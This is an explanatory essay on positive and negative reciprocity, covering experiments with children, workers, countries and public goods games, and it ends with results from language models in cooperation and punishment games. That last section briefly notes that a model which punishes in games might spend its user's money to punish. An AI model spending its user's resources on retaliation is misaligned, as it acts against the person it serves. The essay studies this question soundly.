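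The experiment with the shared $10 is more useful here because it measured social pressure after both kind and unkind treatment. Malmendier and colleagues estimate that people felt about as much pressure to share with someone who had been kind to them as with a stranger, but less with someone who had been unkind. So an audience may make people look more generous without making them equally restrained towards someone who has wronged them.

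People who seem to be rewarding a benefactor would sometimes treat someone else the same way. In *Experimental comparison of direct, general, and indirect reciprocity*, Herne, Lappalainen and Kestilä-Kekkonen (2013) had people who had received money from someone divide another sum. Participants responded to their earlier treatment just as strongly when dividing money with someone new as with the original giver, and intentions made no difference. A person who passes a kindness on may simply have learned what counts as a normal amount to share.

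### How the responses develop in children

If punishing required less understanding of other people than rewarding, children should be able to punish at a younger age than they can reward. *The Development of Theory of Mind and Positive and Negative Reciprocity* tested this with 104 Japanese preschoolers, aged 4.4 years on average. Theory of mind is the ability to understand that other people have their own beliefs and intentions. In a standard test of one part of it, a character puts a ball in a chest and leaves the room, and another character then moves the ball. Children pass if they realise that the first character will look in the chest, and about half of the preschoolers passed.

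The children then played an ultimatum game in pairs with two fruit-scented erasers. Afterwards, the child who had responded to the offer got two more erasers and could share them or keep both.

Only children who had passed the test tended to repay a fair offer by sharing. Those who passed were no more likely to reject unfair offers, and may even have rejected fewer. Passing was still linked to sharing after the researchers accounted for age.

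Children who shared gave up an eraser, but those who rejected an unfair offer gave up nothing, because the offer gave them no erasers. So although the result suggests that rewarding depends on understanding other minds and punishing doesn't, the test may instead predict which children make sacrifices, whatever their reason. The samples were also small. Twenty-seven responders received a fair or generous offer and 25 received an unfair one, which only 8 rejected.

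*Paying Back People Who Harmed Us but Not People Who Helped Us* provides stronger evidence of a difference. In five experiments with 330 children aged four to eight, children who had been harmed retaliated against the person responsible. Children who had been helped responded with kindness but didn't direct it specifically at their helper, even though they remembered who it was, so their generosity didn't yet meet the definition of positive reciprocity.

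Other research seems to find that children repay kindness earlier. Vaish, Hepach and Tomasello (2018) describe an experiment in which three-year-olds, but not two-year-olds, were more likely to share with a puppet that had shared with them. However, the three-year-olds may have become more generous to everyone after receiving something. To show that they were repaying the puppet, experimenters would have to let them share with somebody else instead.

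Young children also respond to intentions. In *Giving Is Nicer than Taking*, Vogelsang and Tomasello had a puppet divide items by either giving some from its own pile or taking some from the child's. Preschoolers' responses depended on the puppet's social intention, much as adults in Keysar's experiments responded differently to giving and taking. Children may find it easier to recognize that someone is being nice than to predict where a character with a false belief will look for a ball.

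Punishing may start as a reaction to getting less and become more dependent on intentions as children grow up. *The Development of Theory of Mind* cites experiments with people aged 10 to 20 in which the younger ones were more likely to reject unfair offers that the proposer hadn't intended.

### Anger and gratitude

In the Zurich results, removing the intention behind an act weakened rewarding and punishing by about the same proportion. This suggests that the two share a step, in which people judge whether someone meant to help or hurt them before they respond. The two could still differ after that step, with people using one process to work out k in the formula and then responding to it with a separate ρ+ and ρ−.

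Anger and gratitude are the obvious candidates for the separate motives. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues asked some workers how they felt about their manager's choice, on a scale from −2 (very unhappy) to +2 (very happy). In the anonymous version, ratings averaged −1.60 after unkind treatment and +1.70 after kind treatment. When workers could be hired again, the averages were nearly the same, at −1.40 and +1.80, but rewarding rose by 33 points and punishing fell by 19, though the fall wasn't statistically significant in a stricter analysis. So people can feel much the same about how they're treated and still respond differently when their job depends on it.

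Happiness and unhappiness aren't quite the same as gratitude and anger. A 2006 experiment by Bartlett and DeSteno measured gratitude more directly and found that people who had received help were more helpful in return because they felt grateful. But *Gratitude, indebtedness, and reciprocity* reports a replication in which receiving help didn't make people more helpful, and neither gratitude nor a feeling of being indebted was related to how much they helped.

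In *Willing and able to reciprocate*, Kassner predicted that people reward others when they have both the mental energy to think and the motivation to be kind, and that they retaliate more automatically. The preschool results fit this prediction, but they would also fit any theory in which rewarding is harder to learn. The workers who held back when they could lose their jobs for retaliating show that people can sometimes control retaliation.

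If rewarding and punishing both depend on how a person judges intentions, that judgement would affect the correlation between them. People who rarely think about why others act as they do should respond weakly to both kindness and unkindness, which would make the correlation more positive. Suspicious people should make it more negative. Someone who sees a favour as a sales tactic and a late reply as an insult will reward little and punish a lot, even if she is no more vengeful and no less grateful than anyone else.

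## How rewarders and punishers fare, and how countries differ

Someone like Ana should find it easier than Boris to keep a friend or a job. Researchers can check this with the German panel, because the same people answered questions about their reciprocity and about their work, friends and satisfaction with life. In 2006 Dohmen and colleagues estimated how those outcomes differed with one extra point on each seven-point reciprocity scale, after controlling for the other score, education, sex and other characteristics.

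| Outcome | One more point of positive reciprocity | One more point of negative reciprocity |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly working hours | +0.22 | No clear difference |
| Chance of having worked overtime last month | +2.1 percentage points | −1.2 percentage points |
| Days of sick leave in a year | No clear difference | +0.4 to +0.5 |
| Monthly pay | +2% | No clear difference |
| Chance of being unemployed | −1.0 percentage points | +0.7 percentage points |
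| Number of close friends | +0.22 | −0.08 |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | +0.17 | −0.10 |

The differences are modest. People who score 7 for positive reciprocity work about 27 minutes a week longer than people who score 5, and earn about 4% more a month. Each additional point of positive reciprocity is associated with nearly as much extra life satisfaction as being married, but the gap in satisfaction between people with and without a job is more than six times as large.

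Some of the estimates are also uncertain. The link with working hours is only just statistically significant, and the link between negative reciprocity and sick leave is not significant at the usual level. Rewarders also don't seem to earn more per hour. When Dohmen and colleagues controlled for hours worked, the 2% difference in pay shrank to 0.5%, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

*Homo Reciprocans* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2009), the published version, reaches similar conclusions but puts more emphasis on negative reciprocity. Its abstract reports that negative reciprocity tends to reduce effort. In the 2006 figures, the evidence for this would be the lower chance of overtime and the uncertain result for sick leave, since total hours showed no effect. A 2008 version of *Homo Reciprocans* adds that firms don't pay vengeful workers less, but that these workers are more likely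 to be unemployed. Both earlier versions highlight friendship and happiness, while the published abstract mentions only pay, effort and unemployment.

### How reciprocity could affect a career

Dohmen and colleagues suggest that workers who repay good treatment with effort keep their jobs longer. They cite an experiment by Brown, Falk and Fehr in which firms and workers could stay together for many rounds but nothing forced workers to make an effort. The relationships that lasted had started with high wages and high effort.

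Workers may also put in overtime to win a promotion, which isn't positive reciprocity because they expect to gain from it. This motive should fade as retirement approaches, but in the German panel the link between positive reciprocity and effort is stronger among older workers. That fits reciprocity better than a desire for promotion.

Negative reciprocity could lead people to lose their jobs in two ways. A vengeful employee might resign after a dispute, or might stay and retaliate by doing less, which would give an employer who expected this a reason to dismiss them first. Retaliation can be expensive. Dohmen and colleagues mention research by Krueger and Mas, who found that the dangerous rise in defective Bridgestone/Firestone tyres came during the most contentious period of a long strike. The unemployment figures don't include why anyone lost a job, so they can't show whether vengeful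 people resign more often or employers dismiss them more often.

Vengeful people might also take longer to find new work. *Reciprocity and the Interaction Between the Unemployed and the Caseworker*, by van den Berg, Kesternich and colleagues, linked a survey of long-term unemployed people in Germany to official records of how caseworkers had treated them. People high in negative reciprocity who faced a strict regime tended to put less effort into finding a job. If that is retaliation, it mostly hurts the person retaliating. Part of the link between negative reciprocity and unemployment may therefore depend on how officials treat people, and not only on what happened in their last job.

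### Other explanations for the German results

The outcomes could also affect reciprocity. Losing a job may make someone bitter, and people with many friends have more favours to return. The timing of the data doesn't rule this out, because the figures for friends and sick leave come from 2003 and 2004, before the panel first included questions about reciprocity.

Another problem is that people reported both their reciprocity and their outcomes. Those who adjust their answers about reciprocity to look good may also exaggerate how many friends they have and how satisfied they are. That alone would produce several of the patterns in the table.

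Goodwill towards everyone would produce them too. In the simple model of questionnaire answers described earlier, goodwill raises the positive score and lowers the negative one by the same amount. If an outcome depends only on goodwill, the two scores should therefore predict it equally well, in opposite directions. To compare them fairly, one has to allow for the fact that people differ more in negative reciprocity. Suppose the standard deviations are the same as in the longer questionnaire, 0.89 for positive reciprocity and 1.40 for negative. A rise of one standard deviation then goes with:

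- life satisfaction: 0.15 points higher for positive reciprocity, 0.14 lower for negative
- unemployment: 0.9 percentage points lower for positive, 1.0 higher for negative
- overtime: 1.9 percentage points more likely for positive, 1.7 less likely for negative

The two effects in each of these pairs are almost equal and opposite. The figures for friends are less even (0.19 more and 0.11 fewer), though the difference is within the margin of error. Pay is the exception, because negative reciprocity doesn't lower it. So a single reciprocity score can't describe how these people fare, but a single sensitivity to both good and bad treatment, combined with general goodwill, could explain most of the results.

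Personality might explain both reciprocity and success. Conscientious people report more positive and less negative reciprocity, and they would presumably work longer hours and keep their jobs anyway. The panel measured reciprocity in 2005, so its 2009 data on outcomes can be used to test this. After controls for the Big Five, trust, altruism, patience, willingness to take risks and people's sense of control over their lives, positive reciprocity no longer predicted life satisfaction or unemployment. Negative reciprocity still predicted slightly more unemployment, but it now predicted slightly higher life satisfaction.

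That test may remove too much, because people who return favours may end up with more trustworthy friends and so learn to trust others. Controlling for trust would then hide part of the benefit of returning favours. Still, the test suggests that the correlations with happiness are weak evidence of what would happen to Boris if he became less vengeful but otherwise stayed the same.

Trust also mattered in particular when Caliendo, Fossen and Kritikos (2010) used the German panel to study how trust and both kinds of reciprocity relate to who starts, runs and closes a business. Entrepreneurs were more trusting than employees but much less trusting than managers. Because trusting people also tend to report more positive and less negative reciprocity, researchers who leave trust out could mistake its effects for those of reciprocity.

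### When an employer treats people badly

A pension cut in the Netherlands provides better evidence about cause and effect. In 2006 the government made early retirement less generous for public employees born in 1950 or later. A typical employee with 40 years of service who retired at 62 years and three months would now receive 64% of his pay, while a colleague born in 1949 would still receive 70%. Montizaan, Dohmen and colleagues compared 2,775 men born in 1950 with 2,512 born in 1949 in *The impact of negatively reciprocal inclinations on worker behavior* (2015). Since the two groups differed little except in age, any sudden difference in motivation at the cutoff was probably due to the reform.

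The men rated on a five-point scale how well a statement about having trouble motivating themselves at work described them. Those who had lost pension rights were less motivated, and each additional standard deviation of negative reciprocity lowered their motivation by a further 0.14 to 0.15 points. Men who scored below the median for negative reciprocity showed no significant drop. Positive reciprocity made no detectable difference to how the men reacted, although it should have made one if both scores reflected the same trait.

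Two years after the reform, the two groups had nearly identical reciprocity scores, so the cut didn't seem to make people more vengeful and reverse causation is an unlikely explanation. The reaction seems to have been about fairness as well as money. It was almost four times as strong in organisations where a larger share of colleagues had kept their old pension rights, though this difference was only marginally significant.

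The men's birthdays determined who lost out, but vengefulness wasn't randomly assigned, so a related trait could explain the result. People high in neuroticism report more negative reciprocity, and they might take any loss harder, whether or not anyone was to blame. Montizaan and colleagues did find that the result was unchanged when they controlled for depression. A larger difficulty is that a worker may lose motivation without giving anything up. If he does less for the same salary, he is withholding help, and the study didn't measure what he did.

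Krueger and Friebel (2022) used work records from a professional services firm that unexpectedly raised some consultants' fixed salaries and cut their bonuses. As a result, high performers earned less and low performers earned more. Output and effort fell by 30%, while absences and departures rose. Consultants who could expect to lose from the change drove these effects, and Krueger and Friebel found that these consultants' negative reciprocity lasted for years.

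Retaliation may not explain all of the fall, because smaller bonuses give even a contented consultant less reason to work hard. The departures are easier to attribute to unfair treatment, but someone who can earn more elsewhere might also leave without resentment.

### Political views

Rewarding and punishing may also relate differently to politics. In *Cooperative phenotype predicts economic conservatism, policy views, and political party support*, Claessens, Sibley and colleagues had 926 New Zealanders play eight games for money with anonymous strangers. The players' choices fell into two groups: cooperative decisions, such as giving money away, trusting a partner and returning money to someone who had trusted them, and punishing decisions, such as rejecting low offers and paying to punish defectors or thieves.

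The correlation between the underlying cooperation and punishment scores was −0.20. The statistical model separates what several decisions have in common from the noise in each, so unreliable measurement probably doesn't explain the lack of a positive correlation. General goodwill could still have lowered the correlation, as in other studies of cooperation.

Higher cooperation scores went with left-wing economic views, as the researchers had expected. They had also expected higher punishment scores to go with social conservatism, since social conservatives tend to favour enforcing a group's norms, but that prediction did not hold up.

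More cooperative people were less comfortable with inequality between social groups (standardised effect −0.24). They were more likely to support redistribution, higher payments to jobseekers and single parents, and sacrifices for the environment, and less likely to support a flat tax. These links were weak (correlations of 0.11 to 0.15 after controls), but about as strong as those for age, sex or education. The cooperation score also improved predictions of which party people supported. Cooperative people leaned towards the Greens and away from the National Party, the main conservative party, though neither lean was statistically clear on its own.

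Punishment was unrelated to a standard measure of social conservatism, to views on abortion, euthanasia and same-sex marriage, and to party support. People who accepted inequality between groups punished slightly more, but this link weakened once the researchers controlled for income and deprivation.

Claessens and colleagues suspect that punishment in these games reflects competition more than a wish to enforce norms. Nobody met the same partner twice, so punishing couldn't improve anyone's later behaviour, and people who punished more were also more likely to see the world as ruthless. But revenge is just as consistent with this design. If people punish for different reasons, as the games with thieves suggested, their politics may vary too much to show an overall pattern.

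The sample was less representative than the national survey it came from. Of the 2,731 people the researchers reached, about a third ended up in the analysis, and more than two-thirds of those were women. The results also can't show whether cooperative people become left-wing or left-wing views make people more cooperative.

### Differences between countries

Armin Falk and his co-authors used the Global Preference Survey, with about 80,000 participants, to compare whole populations in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (2018). Countries differ considerably in both kinds of reciprocity, but people within a country differ from one another even more. Positive reciprocity, altruism and trust tend to be high in the same countries, but negative reciprocity does not follow this pattern.

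Armed conflict is more frequent in countries where people report more negative reciprocity. Vengeful populations may be quicker to fight, but conflict could also give people more to avenge. Weak courts and police could cause both, since people who can't rely on the state have more reason to retaliate themselves. People may also be more embarrassed to admit to vengefulness in some countries than in others.

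Herding may explain why some cultures value revenge. A thief can drive off a herd in one night but can't steal a field of wheat, so herders have more to gain than farmers from a reputation for hitting back. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen called a culture that values such a reputation a culture of honour. They used herding to explain why white men in the American South, a region partly settled by herders from Scotland and Ireland, responded more aggressively to insults than Northerners did.

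Cao, Enke, Falk, Giuliano and Nunn tested the idea around the world in *Herding, Warfare, and a Culture of Honor* (2021). The traditional stories of herding societies contain more violence, punishment and revenge. Ethnic groups that once depended more on herding have more frequent and more severe conflicts today, and in the Global Preference Survey their descendants report being more willing to take revenge and to punish unfairness.

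A herder who retaliates to deter future thieves expects to gain from it, so he isn't showing negative reciprocity as defined here. His descendants may be showing it if they want revenge even when they have no animals to protect. But some of them still live in places with little policing, where a fierce reputation remains useful, so they may also expect to gain from retaliating.

Comparing migrants with locals is another way to study a country's influence. In the 2006 analysis of the German panel, people who had lived abroad in 1989 scored 0.35 points lower for negative reciprocity than otherwise similar people who had lived in West Germany, and 0.11 points higher for positive reciprocity. The gap for negative reciprocity is about as large as the one between men and women. People who had lived in East Germany scored only 0.08 points lower for negative reciprocity than those who had lived in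 West Germany. However, people who emigrate may not be typical of the countries they leave, and newcomers may be more careful about admitting that they want revenge.

None of these comparisons can settle whether the same people reward and punish. Suppose that countries with more positive reciprocity always had more negative reciprocity too, so that the correlation between country averages was 1, but that the two were unrelated among people in the same country. If differences between countries made up 10% of the variation in each score, the correlation across everyone in the world would be

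0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.10

A researcher could then infer almost nothing about any particular person from a perfect correlation between countries. Country averages could also be negatively correlated even if the most grateful people in every country were the most vengeful. This would happen if countries with strong courts had more gratitude and less revenge.

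## What rewarding and punishing do to cooperation and conflict

Boris may lose jobs and friends because of his grudges, but the people around him could still benefit if fear of him makes others behave better. Ana's favours might encourage a whole office to cooperate, or just attract people who take advantage of her. Experimenters study how rewarding and punishing affect a group by having people play the public goods game with and without the option to do either.

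In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) studied punishment with 112 students in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens a round, and every token contributed to the group paid 0.4 tokens to each of its four members. The students played ten rounds in which they could pay to reduce one another's earnings and ten in which they couldn't. Some kept the same partners, while others got new ones every round. The table shows their average contributions.

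| | Without punishment, all rounds | With punishment, all rounds | Without punishment, final round | With punishment, final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same partners | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New partners | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

In the final round without punishment, 53% of the students with fixed partners contributed nothing, while 82.5% of the same students contributed everything they had in the final round with punishment.

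Positive reciprocity helps to explain why contributions collapse without punishment. A student who wants to match what others give can respond to a free rider only by giving less. As Rand, Dreber and colleagues (2009) point out in *Positive interactions promote public cooperation*, this harms everyone in the group, including those who contributed, and gives them a reason to give less too. Punishment lets people respond to the free rider alone. In Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups, students who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average lost roughly two-thirds of that round's earnings to punishment.

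The threat of punishment worked before anyone carried it out. When students first played without punishment, contributions jumped in the first round that allowed it. Students who got new partners every round had almost no chance of benefiting from a target's better behaviour, so their punishment fits the definition of negative reciprocity. Students with fixed partners may also have punished to gain from the target's better behaviour in later rounds.

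### When people can choose their group

Fehr and Gächter's students had to play both versions, but people given a choice might avoid any group that could punish them. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach tested this in 2006 with 84 people in seven groups of 12. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) reports the results and several follow-ups. In each of 30 rounds, participants chose a community with or without sanctions, then played a public goods game with those who had made the same choice. Members of the community with sanctions could spend one token to take three tokens from someone or to give someone one token.

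Only 37% of participants chose the community with sanctions in the first round, and at first they earned less than the others (38 tokens against 44) because they punished free riders heavily. But from the fifth round on, high contributors in the community with sanctions earned more than free riders in the community without them. By the last round, 93% of participants had chosen sanctions. Over the whole experiment, people contributed an average of 18.3 of their 20 tokens with sanctions and 2.9 without. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses these results as the human baseline for language models playing the same game.

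Members assigned 1.66 punishment tokens for every reward token. Since a punishment token took away three tokens and a reward token added one, punishments changed earnings about five times as much in total as rewards did. Each punishment token a member received was associated with an increase of about 0.4 tokens in their next contribution, while rewards had no clear effect.

In the first round, only 13% of participants chose the community with sanctions, contributed at least 15 tokens and punished low contributors. But 63% of participants always punished as soon as they moved into that community, even though they would have earned more by leaving punishment to others. Some of them may have been conforming rather than acting on a personal wish to retaliate. Groups can learn to punish. In Baum and Richerson's *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* (2025), successive groups of ten students became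 better at coordinating their punishment of free riders with help from earlier groups.

Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the 2006 experiment with 1,008 people in seven European countries. In every country, most participants chose sanctions by the final round (from 64% in Oxford to 97% in Zurich) and contributed far more than those who didn't. But in Oxford and Warsaw, they didn't earn significantly more. Judging from their contributions and earnings, sanctions still cost each member about 6 tokens in Oxford and 5 in Warsaw in the final round, compared with 0.2 in the original experiment. Punishment can therefore sustain cooperation while using up most of what people gain from it.

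### Why a threat costs less than a reward

A simple calculation shows when punishment is cheap. Take Fehr and Gächter's group of four, and suppose that a token spent on punishing or rewarding changes someone's earnings by three. A member who keeps his 20 tokens instead of contributing them gives up the 8 he would have got back, so he gains 12. The others can make free riding unprofitable by spending 5 tokens to punish him, which costs him 15. They can also do it by promising to spend 5 tokens to reward him if he contributes, which earns him 15. In each round, the group therefore has to spend:

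- on punishment: 5 × the number of free riders
- on rewards: 5 × the number of contributors

Rewards cost nothing when all four group members free ride, but they cost 20 tokens in every round when all four contribute. Punishment costs 20 tokens when all four free ride and nothing when all four contribute, so groups that punish tend to lose money at first and do better later.

The rewards add to the group's total earnings, because recipients get three tokens for each one spent. But each member would earn even more by collecting rewards and giving none, so rewarding creates another public goods problem that returns each round. Punishing creates the same problem only when somebody free rides.

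*The Effect of Rewards and Sanctions in Provision of Public Goods* (Sefton, Shupp and Walker, 2007) found the pattern this calculation predicts. In its groups of four, a token of reward moved 10 cents from one person to another, and a token of punishment cost both people 10 cents. Rewards raised contributions at first, but people gave fewer rewards over time, and contributions fell below those of groups that could neither reward nor punish. Punishment kept contributions higher, although it reduced earnings in the early rounds. Contributions and earnings were highest in groups that could both reward and punish. *Which is the ideal sanction for cooperation?* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2018) likewise found that cooperation rose greatly when third parties could both reward and punish.

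In one of Gürerk's follow-ups, rewards failed to sustain contributions even though they were worth three times what they cost. Of the participants who could choose between a community with rewards and one without sanctions, 76% initially chose rewards. When the choice was between punishment and no sanctions, only 31% initially chose punishment. But contributions averaged 10.1 tokens in the community with rewards and 18.7 in the one with punishment, and by the last round the averages were 7.0 and 20.0.

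Putting one person in charge of the rewards didn't help either. When Gürerk let team leaders choose between rewarding and punishing, almost all started with rewards, but most eventually switched to punishment. Cooperation broke down completely in teams whose leaders used rewards.

Higher contributions don't always mean higher earnings, though. Gürerk compares the two kinds of society by the share of possible gains that people achieved, which in the second half of the experiment was 67% where punishment was available and 18% where rewards were. But each person could gain at most 12 tokens a round with punishment and 52 with rewards, because rewards created money. People therefore gained about 8 tokens a round with punishment and 9 with rewards, which is roughly the same.

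### When rewards work

Rewards did much better when Rand and colleagues let people recognise one another from round to round. Their 192 participants played in fixed groups of four for 50 rounds. Groups that could only reward contributed as much as groups that could only punish, and they earned more. They also rewarded more as the game went on, whereas Sefton's participants had rewarded less.

When people could both reward and punish, groups that rewarded more earned more, and groups that punished more earned less. Groups more inclined to punish low contributors didn't get higher contributions as a result.

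Recognition probably helped because people could stop rewarding anyone who gave nothing back. Sefton's participants couldn't do this because they never learned who had rewarded them. But recognition makes it harder to tell whether people reward others out of gratitude or to get more rewards later, so the experiment shows that rewarding can sustain cooperation, but not that gratitude alone would.

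*Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding* also attributes some of the disagreement between experiments to anonymity. It cites the value of the rewards as another possible cause. In a study by Vyrastekova and van Soest, rewards worked only if they were worth more to the recipient than they cost the giver. Gürerk's rewards met that condition and still failed, so meeting it doesn't seem to be enough.

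Having the option to reward may increase cooperation even if people rarely use it. In *Exploiting a cognitive bias promotes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, adding this option to a repeated prisoner's dilemma raised the median rate of cooperation from 31% to 61%, although players typically chose it less than 4% of the time. The increase may have had little to do with repaying kindness. The proposed explanation is that rewarding looked like a worse version of cooperating, which made cooperating more attractive by comparison.

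### When punishment provokes revenge

Most experiments with results that favour punishment conceal who punished whom, which protects punishers from revenge. Outside the laboratory, people often know who punished them. Rand and colleagues cite experiments by Nikiforakis and others in which free riders punished cooperators, either at random or in revenge. Low contributors rarely punish high contributors in the United States or Britain, but they often do in Greece and Oman.

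Lo Iacono and colleagues had planned to include laboratories in New York, Santiago and Abu Dhabi, but the pandemic forced them to drop all three. Their results therefore don't show whether people would also choose sanctions in large numbers in places where contributing doesn't protect them from punishment.

Willingness to punish also varies widely. In *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006) asked people in 15 populations whether they would pay to punish someone who had shared nothing with a third person. About 28% of the Tsimane of Bolivia and the Hadza of Tanzania would, compared with over 90% of the Gusii and Maragoli of Kenya. A rule that relies on members to punish free riders could work well in one of these populations and fail in another.

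The threat of punishment encourages cooperation only if people expect to be safe when they cooperate. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (2025) found that giving punishers a bonus for punishing made cooperation less stable, perhaps because people expected these punishers to punish them whether or not they cooperated.

People who punish may end up worse off. In *Winners don't punish* (Dreber, Rand and colleagues, 2008), 104 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs. In some games, players could cooperate, defect or pay 1 unit to take 4 from their partner. The option to punish raised cooperation from 21% to 52% of choices in one version of the game and from 43% to 60% in another, but didn't significantly change average earnings.

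People who punished more earned less, and in one version none of the five highest earners ever punished. High earners usually responded to a defection by defecting, while low earners were more likely to pay to punish.

The punishers may still have helped the high earners. Players got new partners after each game and didn't know their past behavior, so fear of meeting a punisher could have made people cooperate with everyone, including those who never punished. The high earners would then have benefited from the punishers' sacrifices, much as Cooperators benefit from Reciprocators in Bowles and Gintis's model.

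Some punishment escalated. In one six-round game, a player cooperated, her partner defected, and the two then punished each other repeatedly until she had lost 20 units and he had lost 14. They would have lost nothing if both had defected throughout, and gained 6 each if both had cooperated.

### How one mistake can start a feud

A feud can even start by accident. Suppose Carl and Dana play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before ($3 each if both cooperate, $1 each if both defect, and, if only one defects, $5 for the defector and nothing for the other). Both begin by cooperating, and both always cooperate after the other cooperates, so their reciprocation rate, written P(C|C), is 1. In round 3, Carl presses the wrong button and defects.

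What happens next depends on their forgiveness rate, P(C|D), which is how often they cooperate after the other has defected. If both are strict retaliators, it is zero, and they simply copy each other's last move (C is cooperate and D is defect):

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carl | C | C | D | C | D | C |
| Dana | C | C | C | D | C | D |

Dana defects in round 4 to answer Carl's mistake. Carl has returned to cooperating, so he takes her move as a new offence and answers it in round 5. They then take turns defecting until the game ends. A second mistake could end the cycle or make things worse. If Carl accidentally defects in round 4 as well, both will defect in every round after that.

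If Carl and Dana never again cooperate with someone who has defected, one mistake causes lasting defection. Dana defects from round 4 onward and Carl from round 5 onward.

Now suppose each player has a one-in-three chance of forgiving any defection. When one of them cooperates instead of retaliating, the feud ends. The table compares their combined earnings over the ten rounds.

| Response to a defection | Joint earnings |
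|---|---|
| Forgive one in three | About $57 |
| Always retaliate once | $52 |
| Never cooperate again | $34 |

Without the mistake, they would have earned $60. Forgiving more often would bring them closer to that, but it would also tempt Carl to defect on purpose. A defection earns him an extra $2. Dana retaliates two times in three, which costs him $3 in the next round, so he loses $2 on average and just breaks even. If Dana forgave more than a third of defections, Carl could profit by defecting now and then.

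Carl and Dana at least protect themselves by defecting in return. Paying to punish can produce the same cycle with greater losses, because the person taking revenge also pays each time.

One of the games that Dreber and colleagues describe illustrates how forgiveness can lead a partner to cooperate but leave the forgiving player with less. A player kept cooperating after her partner had defected twice. He then cooperated for the remaining three rounds, but she finished with 2 units and he finished with 14.

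### Which mixtures sustain cooperation

Someone who rewards kindness and never punishes or withholds help is easy to exploit. If Dana cooperated no matter what Carl did, he would earn $3 a round by cooperating and $5 by defecting, so her generosity would give him no reason to return it.

Someone who punishes unkindness but never rewards kindness has the opposite weakness. If Dana always defected, Carl would earn nothing by cooperating and $1 by defecting. She could make him cooperate by threatening to punish him for defecting, but he would have no reason to do more than he needed to avoid punishment. Employers in Fehr, Gächter and Kirchsteiger's experiment gave workers a reason to do more by rewarding those who exceeded their contracts.

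A group can avoid both weaknesses without every member doing both jobs, because free riders punish too. A few people like Boris could protect many people like Ana if they punish only free riders and stop once the free riders cooperate. A group made up only of people like Boris would have little kindness to protect, and any mistake could start a conflict among its members.

The best mix of reward and punishment also depends on whether people can recognise one another. In the experiments, a credible threat of punishment that people rarely have to carry out tends to work best among anonymous strangers. When people meet repeatedly and know who did what, rewards can sustain cooperation just as well and leave everyone richer, provided people are willing to stop rewarding free riders and forgive often enough that a single mistake doesn't lead to repeated retaliation.

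## How language models reward and punish

Researchers have also tried these games on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A prompt explains the rules and asks for a decision, so researchers can give a model a chance to cooperate and a chance to punish within minutes. Reciprocity involves giving something up, but a model that spends 6 of its 100 points loses nothing of value to it, because the points are only numbers in a text. Its choices still matter because companies are starting to let models buy, sell and negotiate for people, and a model that spends points to punish in a game might also spend its user's money to punish.

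Repeating a game with one model also reveals less than repeating it with different people. A hundred runs of one model are more like one person answering the same question a hundred times, so they show how that model responds to that prompt. To learn whether models that reward more also punish more, a researcher has to compare different models.

### Separate chances to cooperate and to punish

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared ten models from five developers. They ran each model 100 times on each of six games, adapted from those Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand had used with people. The models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

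In the prisoner's dilemma, both players start with 100 points and choose at the same time whether to keep them or give them to the other player, who receives double. In the punishment game, the model reads in the prompt that it gave its partner 50 points, which doubled to 100, and that the partner gave nothing, leaving the model with 50 points and the partner with 200. The model can then give up 6 points to take 30 from the partner. In another game, one stranger takes points from a second stranger, and the model can punish the taker on the same terms.

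Five of the models are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The last column of the table gives the lowest offer each model would accept, on average, in an ultimatum game over 100 points.

| Model | Cooperated | Punished its own partner | Punished for a third party | Lowest acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 13 | 98 | 10 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 16 | 4 | 59 | 7 |
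| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | 100 | 100 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 3 | 74 | 81 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 90 | 95 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0 | 79 | 100 | 22 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 92 | 97 | 20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking (reasoning) | 96 | 74 | 100 | 22 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 96 | 100 | 28 |
| Qwen3-30B with extended thinking (reasoning) | 0 | 57 | 59 | 21 |

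The models show all four combinations of cooperating and punishing. GPT-4o usually cooperated and rarely punished its partner, DeepSeek-V3 did the opposite, Gemini 2.0 Flash did both and o1 did neither. Across the ten models, the correlation between cooperating and punishing a partner is 0.18. With so few models, the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7, and the evidence is weaker still because the ten are five pairs of closely related models.

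Cooperating in this game isn't positive reciprocity, though, because both players choose at the same time and the model has no kindness to repay. The human experiment included a trust game, but Li and Shirado replaced it with the prisoner's dilemma to keep the set-up simple. They also had models divide 100 points with a partner who had none and had done nothing, and GPT-4o gave away exactly half in 99% of trials. Its cooperation may come from general goodwill. A generous model could be slow to punish for the same reason, like Ana in the example with a single sensitivity.

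DeepSeek-V3's choices resemble Boris's, but it could have made them all without any negative reciprocity, because a preference for equal payoffs would explain them. The model isn't stingy, since it gave away 49 of its 100 points on average when its partner had none, even though each point was worth only one to the partner. Giving away half makes the two equal. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each point would have been worth two to the partner, it almost always kept its points, but there both players start with 100 and are already equal. After the partner has kept the model's gift, the partner is 150 points ahead, and punishing narrows the gap.

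Inequality can't explain GPT-4o's choices. It punished in only 13 of 100 trials when its partner was 150 points ahead, but in 98 when a stranger who had robbed someone else was 30 points ahead. The price of punishing was the same in both games. GPT-4o may be readier to punish on someone else's behalf than on its own, or it may have punished the robber more because the robber took points while the partner only failed to give any. People also judge taking more harshly. A fairer comparison would have the partner rob GPT-4o.

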